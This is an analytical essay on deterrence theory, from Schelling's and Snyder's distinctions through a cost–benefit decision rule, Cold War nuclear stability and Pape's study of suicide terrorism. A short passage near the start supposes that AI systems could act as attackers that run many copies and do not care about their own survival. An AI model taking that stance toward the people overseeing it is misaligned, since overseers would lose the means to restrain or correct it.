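# Deterrence failure against actors indifferent to retaliation

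## How deterrence works and the ways it can fail

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the potential attacker expect to lose more than he would gain. The practice is much older than nuclear weapons, and criminal law depends on it, but most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to deter the other. That theory assumes an attacker whom the defender can identify, who has something the defender can strike, and who would mind losing it.

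Threats of retaliation may not deter every attacker. A suicide bomber expects to be dead before anyone can punish him. Investigators may never learn who was behind a cyberattack. A sect that looks forward to the end of the world may be willing to die in it. Threats may also fail against AI systems, which can run as many copies, hold no territory and may not care whether they survive. Whether threats can restrain such actors, and what else might, depends on which part of the deterrence mechanism fails.

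*Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) traces the modern study of threats to the economist Thomas Schelling and his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. The book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes two uses of force. An army can take or hold something by strength. It can also hurt people, which gains nothing directly and, revenge and sport aside, serves only to make someone change his behavior to avoid more pain. Hurting works only on a victim who "can feel pain or has something to lose," whereas strength also works on weeds and floods because it doesn't depend on what the target wants.

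Schelling's everyday example of deterrence is a driver who pushes into an intersection, threatening damage to both cars. He hopes the other driver values his car or his limbs, sees him coming, and has control of the wheel. Schelling adds that the threat will not work against an unmanned vehicle. Most of the ways deterrence can fail involve at least one of the driver's three hopes being wrong.

### Defense, incapacitation and compellence

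Defense is the first of three things that resemble deterrence but work differently. The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out to join deterrence and defense in one framework in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Snyder held that deterrence acts on an enemy's intentions, while defense reduces the enemy's capability to do harm. A threat can deter without providing any defense. The United States threatened to destroy Soviet society if the Soviet Union launched a surprise attack. This threat had value only as long as the attack never happened. Schelling observes that a hundred million Soviet deaths would have been useless for stopping the attack, especially if they came afterwards.

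Incapacitation takes away the attacker's ability to act, by killing, confining or disarming him. Lawyers have long distinguished it from deterrence. *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment* (Andenaes, 1966) lists deterrence, reformation and incapacitation as separate effects on the person punished, and classes the effect on everyone else as general prevention. Schelling notes that if jail is meant to keep criminals out of mischief, its success is measured by how many people are behind bars, but if it is meant to frighten people out of crime, its success is measured by how few are. Because confinement stops a person from robbing banks whether or not he minds being confined, incapacitation can still be used against people whom no threat would deter, provided that someone can find them in time.

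In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling uses his own term, "compellence", for a threat meant to make someone act, as opposed to a deterrent threat, which is meant to keep him from starting. A defender can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, ideally indefinitely, but to compel he has to start an action, set a deadline, and keep up the pressure until the other side moves. Compellent demands also tend to be vaguer, because "go back" doesn't specify how far, while "stop where you are" needs no explanation.

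Any threat, whether meant to deter or compel, needs a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives someone no reason to stop if he expects to be shot either way.

### Punishment and denial

Snyder's more influential distinction is between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment prevents an attack by threatening to impose a loss on the attacker afterwards, while deterrence by denial prevents it by convincing him that the attack would probably fail. A prison sentence deters bank robbers by punishment, and a good vault deters them by denial. According to a review from Air University Press, punishment adds to the attacker's losses and denial takes away his gains.

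Yamashita, following Snyder, compares how nuclear punishment and denial look to an attacker. Punishment would do enormous damage, but the attacker may think it unlikely because the defender would invite the same in return by carrying it out. Denial would do less damage, which the attacker can roughly estimate, but he can be fairly sure of facing it because troops in his path will fight. The classic studies mostly judged denial more reliable for this reason, but how well it works against attackers indifferent to retaliation is an empirical question.

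Snyder thought that no absolutely sharp line could be drawn between denial and punishment, and the American garrison in Cold War Europe shows why. In a survey of the field reprinted in *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (Osinga and Sweijs, 2021), Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, recalls Snyder's view that the garrison could not have held its ground against a full Soviet assault. It still deterred one, partly by denial, because the Soviets would have needed a bigger attack with less chance of surprise. They would also have had to kill Americans, which strengthened deterrence by punishment by making a nuclear response from Washington more believable.

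### Credibility

Retaliation, the loss that a defender imposes in response to an attack, deters nobody who does not expect it. Credibility is the attacker's belief that the defender would carry out the threat. It has two parts, since the attacker has to believe both that the defender is able to retaliate and that he would choose to. (Between nuclear powers, ability came to mean second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.)

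The harder part is usually convincing the enemy that the defender would choose to carry out the threat. Schelling writes that nobody doubts federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt American troops would defend France. A threat to defend someone else's territory despite terrible losses may look like a bluff even when it is sincere, whereas a threat to defend one's own is credible without any effort. Schelling's remedy is for the defender to give up his own freedom to back down, as a general does by burning the bridge behind his army. The enemy then has to decide what to do about an opponent who cannot retreat, whatever that opponent would prefer.

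The United States made no clear threat over Korea before 1950 or over Kuwait before 1990. In both cases, according to Mazarr, a strongly motivated aggressor persuaded himself that he could take what he wanted before any decisive response. Neither aggressor was indifferent to retaliation, but both expected too little of it to be deterred.

Schelling also retells an episode from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who supplies London anarchists with explosives walks past the police, who leave him alone because he carries a charge on his body, keeps his hand on the trigger, and has convinced them that he would press it. Schelling argues that this belief protects the chemist whether or not it is true. The story also illustrates that a man who really does not mind dying is hard to threaten and, for the same reason, can make extremely credible threats of his own.

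### A decision rule

Jervis writes in *Deterrence and Perception* that one actor deters another by convincing him that the expected punishment for acting outweighs the expected value. The expected punishment depends on how bad and how likely the punishment seems to him. Yamashita gives an older formula from the political scientist Alexander George, under which deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that p(C + R) > (1 − p)B. Here p is the probability of retaliation, C the cost of attacking, R the damage from retaliation, and B the benefit.

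George's formula is awkward for some of the attackers who matter most here. It credits the attacker with his benefit only if nobody retaliates, whereas a bomber who wants to destroy a building gets what he wanted whatever happens next. Its single probability also covers both the chance that the defender finds out who did it and the chance that he then responds. And it has no term for what the attacker faces if he does nothing. A fuller rule repairs all this. An attacker attacks when

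**qG − k − arL > V**

where

- q is the chance that the attack succeeds, and G is the value of success to him;
- k is the cost of mounting the attempt;
- a is the chance that the defender identifies him;
- r is the chance that retaliation then follows;
- L is the loss he would feel from it;
- V is the value to him of not attacking.

Denial works by lowering q or raising k. Punishment works through the product arL, and credibility enters through r. Assurances and concessions raise V.

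Each of these quantities is the attacker's own estimate. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) reports from research on rule-breaking that people's behavior depends on the risk of punishment they perceive, which often differs widely from the actual risk. A government that kept its method of tracing attackers entirely secret would therefore get no deterrence from it, however well the method worked.

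Suppose an attacker thinks he has an even chance of success (q = 0.5), values success at 100, and would spend 10 on the attempt. He believes the defender would identify him with probability 0.9 and, after identifying him, would retaliate with probability 0.8. Retaliation would cause him a loss of 200. The expected value of attacking is therefore 50 − 10 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 200) = −104. Doing nothing is worth 0, so he does not attack. The numbers are invented, but each can be changed separately to see its effect.

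| Attacker | What changes | Value of attacking | Value of not attacking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | nothing | −104 | 0 | does not attack |
| Indifferent | L = 0 | 40 | 0 | attacks |
| Anonymous | a = 0.05 | 32 | 0 | attacks |
| Out of reach | r = 0 | 40 | 0 | attacks |
| Cornered | V = −120 | −104 | −120 | attacks |
| Indifferent, facing strong defenses | L = 0, q = 0.05 | −5 | 0 | does not attack |

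Because a, r and L are multiplied together, the threat is worth nothing if any of them is zero. Otherwise, a higher value of one can make up for a lower value of another. In this example, the threat must be worth at least 40 to deter the attacker. With the other values unchanged, a 25 percent chance of identification is enough, as is a 23 percent chance that retaliation follows identification. A defender with only a 5 percent chance of identifying the attacker could in principle compensate by raising the loss from 200 to more than 1,000. But if the attacker is indifferent to retaliation, L is zero, and the attack is still worth 40 to him even if the defender is certain to identify him and retaliate.

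Denial can deter that attacker because q and k lie outside the product. He would not attack if defenses pushed his chance of success below 10 percent, or if anything raised the cost of the attempt above 50. A threat of punishment, however, can prevent attacks that nobody knows how to stop, because the ordinary attacker's attack would be worth only −54 even if he were certain to succeed.

The cornered attacker faces the same threat as before. He is just as easy to identify, believes the retaliation will come, and wants to avoid it, but he attacks because he thinks doing nothing would be worse. Schelling saw this danger in a crisis, when an enemy who believes he is about to be attacked anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike quickly. The rule leads to the same conclusion. If the attacker expects the same punishment whatever he does, V falls to −144, attacking is better than waiting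 by 40, and the threat has no effect.

Mazarr puts Japan in 1941 in this category because its leaders thought they faced national ruin unless they acted. Jervis instead stresses that many of those leaders underestimated the loss because they expected the United States to fight a limited war and then settle. Both accounts may well be right, and the case shows that it can be hard to tell which term caused a deterrence failure.

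The rule also simplifies by adding up gains and losses without accounting for attitudes toward risk. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests a proposal for deterrence between states racing to build advanced AI. It points out that a risk-averse government might hold back even where the expected value favored going ahead, and that fear or ambition could push leaders the other way.

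### Four conditions often run together

Claims that an enemy "cannot be deterred" tend to combine several reasons. The 2002 United States National Security Strategy said that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists, citing both their search for martyrdom and their statelessness. *Deterring Terrorism*, by Trager and Zagorcheva, separates three claims in the debate: that terrorists are irrational, that many are willing to die and so do not fear punishment, and that they have no "return address" for retaliation. The last claim combines two problems, since a defender may be unable to identify the attacker or may have nothing to strike in response. The resulting four conditions call for different remedies.

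An attacker is *indifferent to retaliation* when it values the threatened loss, L, at or near zero. L can even be negative, when the attacker welcomes the punishment. Jervis gives the example of Theodore Roosevelt, who warned during an internal conflict in Cuba that he would send troops if the fighting damaged American property. Both factions thought that American intervention would help them, so both began harassing Americans.

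Indifference is easy to confuse with determination, but only a determined attacker might yield to a larger threat. In the 1960s American officials expected the threat of a long and punishing war to make North Vietnam give up on reunification. According to Jervis, they worked hard to make the threat credible but missed the real difficulty, which was that the North would rather fight that war than concede. Its leaders may have cared about the damage but wanted reunification more. In the worked example, raising G from 100 to 400 makes the attack worth 46 even though L is still 200.

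*Irrationality* is a failure to weigh costs and benefits. Schelling writes that a threat cannot work if a man "cannot hear you, or cannot understand you, or cannot control himself." MIRI notes that deterrence does not require perfect rationality, only that the target takes costs and benefits into account when he decides. Someone with strange beliefs or repellent goals can still do this.

*Anonymity* means that a is low. An anonymous attacker may fear retaliation as much as anyone, but he attacks because he does not expect to suffer it. Better tracing would deter him if he knew about it.

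An attacker with *nothing within reach* has a low r. The defender knows who attacked, and the attacker would hate to lose what he has, but it is hidden, too scattered, or sheltered somewhere the defender cannot or will not strike. If he has nothing at all, L is also zero, and in practice he is as hard to punish as an indifferent attacker.

An indifferent attacker can be fully rational, because rationality in this sense means choosing in line with one's values, whatever they are. In the table he compares 40 with 0 and picks the larger number. The ordinary attacker decided not to attack by the same procedure, but with different values. When defenses cut the indifferent attacker's chance of success from 50 percent to 5 percent, he calls off the attack, which someone who was not weighing consequences at all would have no reason to do. So an attacker who ignores threats of death but avoids guarded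 targets, waits for better odds or switches to cheaper methods is probably indifferent rather than irrational, and a defender who treats him as a madman will overlook the means that still work on him.

### The argument in premises

The common view that deterrence fails against such people is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. A threat of retaliation prevents an attack only if the defender can identify the attacker, can reach something of his, and can thereby cause a loss that he minds.
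2. Some attackers cannot be identified, have nothing within reach, or do not mind the loss.
3. Therefore threats of retaliation will not stop those attackers.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is narrower than the slogan that some people are undeterrable. It concerns only punishment, and does not rule out stopping an attacker through denial, incapacitation or better alternatives to attacking. It also does not cover the cornered attacker, who meets every requirement in the first premise and attacks anyway. This case is possible because the requirements are necessary for a threat to work but not sufficient.

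The first premise, read strictly, is hard to dispute because it means only that a product is zero when one of its factors is zero. For real attackers, though, the factors are rarely zero. Most attackers can be identified with some probability, and most have something a defender might reach with some effort. Whether they can be deterred depends on how far the low factor has fallen and whether the others can make up the difference.

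Most of the disagreement concerns the second premise, especially the question of indifference. L measures the loss from a particular act of retaliation, so an attacker may be indifferent to one threat and vulnerable to another. Jervis remarks that a threat to destroy Cambodia's cities could not have coerced its dictator, Pol Pot, but Pol Pot may still have valued other things. American planners reasoned the same way about Soviet leaders. Harold Brown, then Secretary of Defense, argued that the United States should threaten what those leaders prized, including the military and political sources of the regime's power as well as the lives of its people. Jervis accepts the principle but doubts that Brown followed it through. If Soviet leaders believed their own claims of popular support, they might have expected the party to re-form after a war, and a threat to destroy it would then have frightened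 them much less than Washington supposed. An attacker's willingness to die is therefore not enough to show that he is indifferent to retaliation. One would also have to know what else he cares about and whether anyone could credibly threaten it.

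## What made nuclear deterrence between states stable

The United States and the Soviet Union spent four decades ready to attack each other with nuclear weapons, but neither did. Each had a government that wanted to survive, cities that the other could destroy, and no realistic way of attacking anonymously. Conditions for deterrence by punishment have rarely been better, but the threat of retaliation was still not enough on its own.

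### Why having the bomb was not enough

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Wohlstetter (1958) argued against the view, held by many Western writers in the 1950s, that two nuclear powers would deter each other automatically. A country that loses all its bombers on the runway cannot retaliate, so an enemy able to destroy them has little to fear. To deter that enemy, the country needs to be able to retaliate after being attacked. Wohlstetter called this the ability to "strike second", and it is now known as second-strike capability.

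The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that attacking would be folly for the Soviet Union even if it had ten thousand missiles and America had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand a blast anywhere outside the bomb crater, Wohlstetter put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million.

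Survival was also only one of six requirements for a retaliatory force. The force had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses there, and destroy its targets despite any shelters. A weapon with an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the last five requirements would meet all of them only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Different weapons had trouble with different requirements. Submarines, for example, were hard to find but also hard to send orders to. Shelters could greatly increase the number of weapons needed. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters, but with good shelters it would take about 60.

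A country could not secure its ability to retaliate simply by buying more weapons. Wohlstetter estimated that a single $16 million missile might destroy a bomber squadron that cost half a billion dollars over five years. The United States was then planning to put its first medium-range missiles in Europe. He thought they were unlikely to survive a surprise attack because they would be close to Soviet forces and slow to fuel. They could still have been used to start a war, so they might have provoked the attack they were supposed to prevent.

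By the early 1960s American officials were more confident. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quotes Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, saying that the United States could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the Soviet target system. Missile submarines later became the hardest part of the force to attack. (Whether they will stay that way is an open question. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider whether advanced AI could find or disable hidden arsenals, and are unsure that it could.)

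### Destroying 90 percent of an arsenal

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American Tactical Air Command promised that an air strike would destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee 100 percent. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz uses the episode to show why first strikes are so unattractive.

The decision rule shows how much the last 10 percent matters. Suppose an attacker values crippling his rival's forces at 100 and loses 10 by striking. His rival has 50 warheads. Each surviving warhead has a 60 percent chance of destroying one of the attacker's cities, which he values at 200 each. He is certain to be identified, but he thinks there is only an even chance that his rival will retaliate, since by then retaliating would save nobody.

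If the strike destroys every warhead, it is worth 100 − 10 = 90 to the attacker. If it destroys 90 percent of them, the five that survive would destroy three cities on average, a loss of 600. There is a 50 percent chance that no retaliation comes, so the expected loss is 300 and the strike is worth 100 − 10 − 300 = −210.

| Rival's warheads | Share destroyed | Survivors | Value of striking | Value of waiting | Choice |
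|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 0 | 90 | 0 | strikes |
| 50 | 90% | 5 | −210 | 0 | waits |
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 30 | 0 | strikes |
| 50 | 90% | 5 | −210 | −300 | strikes |

Deterrence can hold even if the attacker thinks his strike will probably succeed. If he expects it either to destroy every enemy warhead or to leave five, striking is better for him than waiting only if he is more than 70 percent sure of destroying them all.

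The third row is a mild version of Rovere's example. The strike is no more accurate, but the arsenal is so small that the one surviving warhead isn't enough to deter the attacker. That result depends on how much he values a city. If the value were 1,000 instead of 200, a single survivor would deter him, and with 50 warheads he would have to be 94 percent sure of a perfect strike. Much of the disagreement between Waltz and Wohlstetter is about this number. Waltz thought that hardly any political goal was worth a small risk to a few cities. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War, and that its leaders might expect to keep the damage from a weak retaliation well below that.

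In the last row the attacker fears being hit first. He sees a 10 percent chance that his rival will strike, an outcome he values at −3,000, so waiting is worth −300. Striking is now the better choice even though he will probably lose cities. Wohlstetter compared a world in which both sides could disarm each other to a gun duel in a Western, where the man who draws second has little hope of surviving. Secure forces on both sides remove most of this fear, because neither side expects the other to gain by striking first.

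They don't remove every reason for striking. Wohlstetter thought that Soviet leaders might see attack as the smaller risk if they faced disastrous defeat in a war elsewhere, or revolt spreading from their satellites into Russia. Waltz found this implausible. He argued that a regime in trouble at home would not save itself by bringing nuclear weapons down on its cities, and that other states would take care not to push a desperate nuclear power further. His first point is convincing, but the second assumes that other states would notice how desperate the regime was.

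### Traceable attacks and few rivals

During the Cold War, there were very few places a missile or a fleet of bombers could have come from. Waltz thought no government would risk setting off a warhead anonymously, because it could never be sure of staying hidden. He added that a state with a bad reputation would have to worry about being blamed for someone else's attack. A state might also pass a weapon to terrorists, which makes tracing harder.

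Having few rivals helped in other ways. Waltz wrote that with two great powers, each always knows which country is dangerous and who has to deal with it. In *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, Narang and Sagan (2022) count effectively three nuclear powers during most of the Cold War: the United States with its British and French allies, the Soviet Union, and China. By 2022 there were nine nuclear states, which raised the number of pairs from three to 36. Most of those pairs have no quarrel, but there are more relationships in which something can go wrong. A force that one country builds to deter a second may also look threatening to a third.

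Waltz did not think that additional nuclear powers had weakened deterrence between the United States and the Soviet Union. A Soviet leader planning a move in Europe had to consider French and British retaliation as well as American, and also watch China, which gave him more reasons for caution. This argument is plausible for planned attacks but less reassuring about misunderstandings, which become more likely as more governments have to interpret one another's alerts.

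### Leaders, control and communication

Retaliation frightens a leader only if he values what it would destroy. At different times, McNamara defined "unacceptable damage" to the Soviet Union as the loss of a fifth to a quarter of its population and half to two thirds of its industry. Waltz thought these figures absurdly high, since rulers want a country left to rule. He noted that more than a quarter of Egyptians lived in four cities.

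A leader who fears retaliation can prevent an attack only if he controls the weapons. The United States made control easier with "fail-safe" procedures. Bombers took off on a serious warning but turned back unless they received an order to continue. If they had instead been told to continue unless recalled, a false alarm and a few broken radios could have led a handful of bomber crews to start a war on their own.

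Control over the weapons was not perfect. At the height of the Cuban crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them without authorization. By the time investigators arrived after the crisis, someone had altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes the incident in *More Will Be Worse*, his reply to Waltz in their joint book.

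Finally, the rivals could talk. Threats and reassurances work only if the other side receives and understands them before it acts. When Hungarians rebelled in 1956, the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, assured the Soviet Union that the United States would not interfere. In 1962 some of the messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and the following year their governments set up a direct teletype link. Satellites and aircraft could not replace this contact because, as Wohlstetter observed of aerial inspection, a camera that finds a missile base cannot show what the men inside intend to do.

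### The dispute between Waltz and Sagan

Waltz concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would probably make war less likely. States could hide a few warheads, no attacker could be sure of finding them all, and even a small chance of losing cities would be enough to deter an attack. Deterrence of this kind requires leaders to be averse to catastrophic risks, but not to be good at calculating.

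Sagan objected that military organizations manage the weapons and have their own habits and interests. He did not claim that leaders are mad. In 1953 General Nathan Twining of the U.S. Air Force argued that the United States should be prepared to consider general war before Soviet forces grew strong enough to destroy it. Truman had fired another general three years earlier for advocating preventive war to the press. Eisenhower also rejected the idea, and asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins.

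Organizations were also slow to protect their own weapons. The U.S. Navy's leaders did not want missile submarines, which competed for money with more traditional ships, and the program's supporters had to seek help from a civilian committee. In the early 1970s the United States tapped a Soviet undersea cable, learned the patrol plans of Soviet missile submarines in the Pacific, and had an American submarine follow each one. Soviet commanders thought these submarines were secure until a spy told them they were not.

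China is a difficult case for both Waltz and Sagan. According to Sagan, it tested a bomb in 1964 but had no confident second-strike capability until the early 1980s, though Waltz would expect a government to fix that problem quickly. But nobody attacked China in those years. American officials sounded out Moscow about a joint strike and, when it refused, dropped the idea partly for fear of Soviet retaliation. In 1969 Soviet forces prepared to attack Chinese nuclear sites, but the Politburo held back at least partly because the United States put its own nuclear forces on alert. China's small arsenal may have helped prevent an attack, but a third country's reaction seems to have mattered more.

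Waltz makes a good case that leaders rarely choose nuclear war. Sagan's evidence concerns whether leaders will keep control of that choice. The American record is worrying on this point because problems arose despite unusually strong civilian control of the military. Sagan's argument is weaker as a forecast of deliberate preventive war, since civilian leaders rejected it in every nuclear case he describes.

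### Near misses

Sagan describes two incidents from October 1962 that show how a war might have started without anyone deciding that it was worth the losses.

On October 28 the North American Air Defense Command received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Officers learned the report was false only when no explosion followed. A radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba, and the control room mistook it for a real one.

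Earlier in the crisis, the Strategic Air Command had put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a test scheduled before the crisis began. Nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the test for the start of an attack.

Unlike the possible misreading at Vandenberg, the mistake at Tampa actually happened, and people believed it. It did not lead to war. A secure arsenal makes war less likely after such a mistake, because a country that can retaliate after being hit can wait to see whether the attack is real. But keeping an arsenal secure also creates dangers. Wohlstetter had warned that dispersing weapons and keeping them on alert would deter a planned attack but lead to more accidents. The Strategic Air Command kept a bomber with thermonuclear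 weapons circling above its radar station at Thule, Greenland, to check whether the station was still working. According to Sagan, nobody in charge imagined that the bomber might crash and set off an explosion that looked like the attack it was there to detect.

### What a war that did not happen can prove

In 2010 Waltz said nuclear weapons had "caused sixty-five years of peace", a remark reprinted in The National Interest's *A TNI Classic*. That peace is weak evidence of how safe those years were. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through 65 years would have been under 4 percent, so the risk was probably lower than that. At 1 percent a year the chance is 52 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is 94 percent. The record does little to distinguish between these last two risks, yet a risk of 1 percent a year means a 63 percent chance of war within a century.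 Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) makes a related point, calling the debate between Waltz and Sagan unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time.

It is also hard to say what caused the peace. Narang and Sagan discuss four explanations: the deterrent effect of the weapons, the absence of a crisis with high enough stakes, a moral taboo or tradition against using them, and the small number of states that had them. They think luck played a large part too. Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because nuclear states also refrained from using the weapons against countries that had none. Near misses, which a count of peaceful years leaves out, suggest a higher risk than Waltz allowed, though nobody knows how many of them could have led to war.

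### Leaders thought to be reckless

In *Crazy States* (1971), the Israeli political scientist Dror gave a name to the fear that some governments would ignore threats that had restrained Moscow and Washington. *Iran as a 'Crazy State'*, an article from the advocacy group Middle East Forum, summarizes his idea of a crazy state as an ideologically aggressive one with irrational or "counter-rational" goals, impulsive decisions and a taste for extreme risks. These traits don't have to go together, since a government with bizarre goals may pursue them patiently.

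In *Complex Determinations*, Beres (2020) distinguishes irrational adversaries from mad ones. He calls a state irrational if it accepts a serious risk of annihilation to get something it values more than survival. Such a state still ranks its goals, so "determined" or "indifferent to retaliation" describes it better than "irrational". Beres thinks other forms of deterrence might work on it, depending on what it prefers.

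Some apparent recklessness may also be deliberate. Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* that looking fully rational does not always help. Once deterrence has failed, retaliating may only bring more destruction, so an enemy might expect a sensible leader to give up. A leader who might lose his temper or control is harder to dismiss. Schelling called a related tactic "the threat that leaves something to chance", and Waltz drew on it to argue that no state can bet heavily on another's rationality. In the decision rule, seeming a little unpredictable raises r, the chance the enemy assigns to retaliation, but seeming too unpredictable may backfire by making the enemy feel cornered.

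Supposedly irrational rulers have acted more cautiously than they spoke. Waltz cites Idi Amin of Uganda, who stopped goading Britain once it seemed British troops might come, and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, who kept a 1977 border conflict with Egypt limited and accepted mediation. A book quoted in The Misesian argues more broadly that leaders who seek nuclear weapons show every sign of wanting their states to survive, whatever they say in public, and that this is largely why they want the weapons. China has had nuclear weapons for more than fifty years without using them in a way that risked its destruction.

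These cases show that wild talk does not reliably predict what a government will risk. They are weaker evidence of what it would do under pressure, because Amin and Qaddafi gave up little by backing down. Japan's leaders, by contrast, already felt cornered in 1941. Nautilus Institute's *Deterrence and the Contemporary Situation in the Middle East* notes that the American sanctions meant to stop Japanese expansion were working, and that this made the leaders more desperate.

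Hitler is the hardest case for deterrence. Waltz thought that nuclear weapons would almost surely have deterred him in the 1930s, when his calculations were realistic, but found it easy to believe that in 1945 he would have fired them whatever the consequences for Germany. By then he was about to lose his country and his life, so retaliation could have taken little more from him. A leader who has long valued his state can therefore become nearly indifferent to retaliation when facing defeat. Waltz answered that nobody would push a nuclear state to total defeat, and that subordinates might disobey. Early in 1945 Hitler apparently ordered the use of poison gas, and no one carried out the order. Narang and Sagan are less hopeful about modern personalist dictators, who face few checks on their decisions.

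### Six conditions

The Cold War rivals met the following conditions most of the time, though sometimes only barely:

1. Each side could retaliate after absorbing a first strike.
2. Each side could tell who had attacked it.
3. There were few nuclear rivals.
4. Leaders valued their states and their own lives, and had a tolerable alternative to attacking.
5. Those leaders controlled the weapons, so that the people who feared retaliation were the ones who decided whether to attack.
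6. The two sides could exchange threats and reassurances in time to affect each other's decisions.

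## Suicide terrorism: indifference to death and concern for a cause

Nuclear deterrence depended on leaders who wanted to live. A suicide attacker does not expect to survive his attack, and the method often requires his death, as when he wears an explosive vest or drives a truck bomb into a building. But besides his own life, he may care about the people he leaves behind and the success of his cause, and retaliation can harm both after he is dead.

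In the decision rule, a suicide attacker's death is part of k, what he loses by mounting the attack whether or not anyone retaliates. L covers any further loss from retaliation, such as harm to his family or a setback to his movement. With the numbers in the worked example, a threat against his family would deter him if he counted the harm to them as a loss of 56 or more (0.72 × 56 ≈ 40).

An attacker may therefore be willing to die because his life is worth little to him, which makes k low, or because he values his life but values the cause more, which makes G high. Different measures might prevent these two kinds of attack, even though they look the same.

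### The attacker and the organization that sends him

Organizations recruit and direct most suicide attackers, and the leaders of these organizations mostly intend to live. If a government deters the leaders, it prevents the attack, but deterring one volunteer achieves little if the leaders can find another.

The political scientist Robert Pape made this distinction central to his work, arguing in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003) that the leaders calculate even if many of the attackers are irrational or fanatical. Leaders also have more to lose. Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) note in *Moving Beyond Deterrence* that terrorist groups rely on a surrounding population for money and recruits. The Armenian group ASALA, for example, quickly cut back its attacks after losing the support of Armenians abroad.

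Organizations also influence what the attacker stands to lose. According to Pape, they use symbols and rituals to present his death as a gift to the nation, and his family often receives material rewards from the organization and its supporters. These rewards can offset a government's threat to punish the family.

### Suicide attacks as coercion

Pape searched a database of world news for every suicide attack from 1980 to 2001. He counted only attacks in which the attacker killed himself, left out any that a state had ordered, and found 188. There were 31 in the 1980s, 104 in the 1990s, and 53 in 2000 and 2001. He thought religious fanaticism was a poor explanation. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, who recruited from a mostly Hindu population and had a partly Marxist ideology, carried out 75 of the attacks, more than any other group.

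He concluded that the attacks were a strategy of coercion. A group too weak to win on the battlefield kills people to make the government give way, which is compellence in Schelling's sense. Of the 188 attacks, 179 belonged to organized campaigns, each with a stated political goal. The main goal was usually to make a state withdraw its forces from land the group considered its home.

Attackers who are willing to die make this strategy more effective. They need no escape route, can get closer to guarded targets, and can adjust the plan at the last moment. Excluding September 11, suicide attacks killed an average of 13 people each, while terrorist incidents overall killed fewer than one. Each attacker's death also makes the next threat more credible, because fear of retaliation evidently did not stop the attacker. The organization gains the same advantage as Conrad's chemist without its leaders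 having to carry the bomb.

Eleven of the campaigns had ended by 2001, and six of those coincided with gains for the group's cause:

| Campaign | Suicide attacks | What the target state did |
|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah against the United States and France in Lebanon, 1983 | 6 | withdrew completely |
| Hezbollah against Israel in Lebanon, 1983–85 | 6 | withdrew partly |
| Tamil Tigers against Sri Lanka, 1990–94 | 14 | opened negotiations |
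| Hamas against Israel, April 1994 | 2 | withdrew from part of Gaza |
| Hamas against Israel, 1994–95 | 7 | withdrew from part of the West Bank |
| Hamas against Israel, 1997 | 3 | released a Hamas leader |

Pape thought this success rate of about half was impressive, since military and economic coercion between states works less than a third of the time by the same standard. But the standard is generous. Israel released the Hamas leader in 1997 to recover agents captured in Jordan after a failed assassination. It had also promised to withdraw from Gaza and parts of the West Bank under the Oslo Accords of 1993, before the attacks counted as forcing it out, although it was missing its deadlines. Pape calls only the first three of the eleven cases in the table clear results of pressure, and in two of those the groups were also fighting by ordinary means.

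Leaders adjusted their campaigns to events, which matters more for deterrence. In early 1994 Hamas announced five attacks in revenge for an Israeli settler's massacre of 29 Palestinians in Hebron. After the first two attacks killed 15 people, Israel's parliament voted to withdraw from Gaza, and Hamas dropped the other three. Mahmoud al-Zahar, a Hamas leader, explained a later pause by saying, "We must calculate the benefit and cost of continued armed operations."

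The choice of targets may also reflect a fear of retaliation. All the states Pape found under attack were democracies. He argued that a group using suicide attacks needs an opponent who will show some restraint, because the opponent could usually respond by devastating the group's whole community. Kurdish militants used suicide attacks against Turkey but not against Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which treated Kurds far more brutally. If Pape's explanation is right, the threat of punishment deterred organizations whose members were willing to die. But suicide attacks may also be harder to organize or publicize in a police state.

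### The dispute over Pape's data

Pape also linked foreign occupation to the growth of suicide terrorism, warning that occupying more countries might produce more attackers. In *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008) objected that his data could not support this because he had "sampled on the dependent variable", collecting only cases in which suicide terrorism had occurred.

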